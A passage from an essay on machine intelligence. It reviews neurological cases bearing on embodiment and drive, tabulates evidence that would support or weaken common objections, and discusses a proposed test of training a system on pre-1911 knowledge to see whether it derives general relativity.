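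The evidence about bodies is also partial. Spinal muscular atrophy weakens the muscles, often so badly that a child never walks. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues reported in 2002 that children with the disease did about as well on intelligence tests as their healthy siblings. Moving around and handling objects must therefore be less important for general intelligence than some theories suggest. But these children could see, hear and feel, and other people talked and played with them, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a mind with no body.

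The most relevant cases for a machine without drives are three patients whom the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described in 1984. All three had damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. They could move normally or nearly so, but left alone they did almost nothing and hardly seemed to think. When someone prompted them, they became active, and their intellectual abilities were normal. People can evidently keep the ability to reason after losing the initiative to use it. A machine with the same condition would work well as a tool that waits for questions, but it would fail Richardson and colleagues' requirement that an intelligent system choose its own problems.

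These cases refute the claim that any one of these losses must destroy intelligence. But all these people still had most of what humans normally have, and those injured as adults had also had a normal upbringing. The cases therefore don't show that a machine could be intelligent if several of these things were left out at once, or that it could become intelligent without ever having had them.

### Evidence that would count either way

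Each objection would be easier to judge if its supporters said in advance what would change their minds. The following observations would be informative.

| Objection | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is only a mechanism | Knowing how it works lets people predict silly failures on easy variations of its tasks | Knowing how it works lets people predict correct answers to new kinds of problem |
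| It only looks things up | Changing its internal picture of a problem gives random errors, or no change | The answer changes to what would be right for the changed problem |
| It lacks an essential part | A machine trained without the part also learns unrelated subjects badly | It learns those subjects as well as a complete machine of the same size |
| It lacks the right drives | Machines with the same data but different rewards differ greatly in what they can learn | They learn the same things and differ only in what they do with them |

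Searle's argument has no row in the table because he accepts that the room would pass every test. Developers already have some of the methods for the missing-part experiments. For example, they could use data filtering or gradient routing to train a model with less social knowledge, then compare how well it does at physics with how well an ordinary model does. A fair comparison would give both models the same amount of training data, so that the filtered one doesn't do worse merely because it had less data.

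Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious test, which The Free Press Journal described in October 2026. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of what Einstein needed already existed by then. He had published special relativity in 1905 and had argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc (43/3,600 of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. A successful system would have to combine these pieces into equations that explain Mercury's orbit without being adjusted to fit it.

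The test also has a good check against copying. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. General relativity predicts about twice as much, 1.75 seconds of arc, from the formula 4*GM*/(*c*²*R*), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Astronomers first measured the effect in 1919, so a system trained on the science of 1911 could find the smaller number in its data but would have to work out the larger one.

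Running the test properly would be difficult. The developers would need a very strict data filter, because a single sentence about curved spacetime could give away the main idea. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models usually train on, so the system might be weak for lack of data. The researchers would also have to avoid hints. If they asked the system to make gravity consistent with special relativity, they would be telling it which problem is worth working on, and choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement.

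Success would be very strong evidence that a machine can make a deep discovery from old knowledge. It would not show that the machine thought as Einstein did, or answer Searle's objection. We would learn much less from failure, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. A more informative version of the test would use many discoveries, large and small, each with its own cut-off date, and compare how often machines and people of the time found them.
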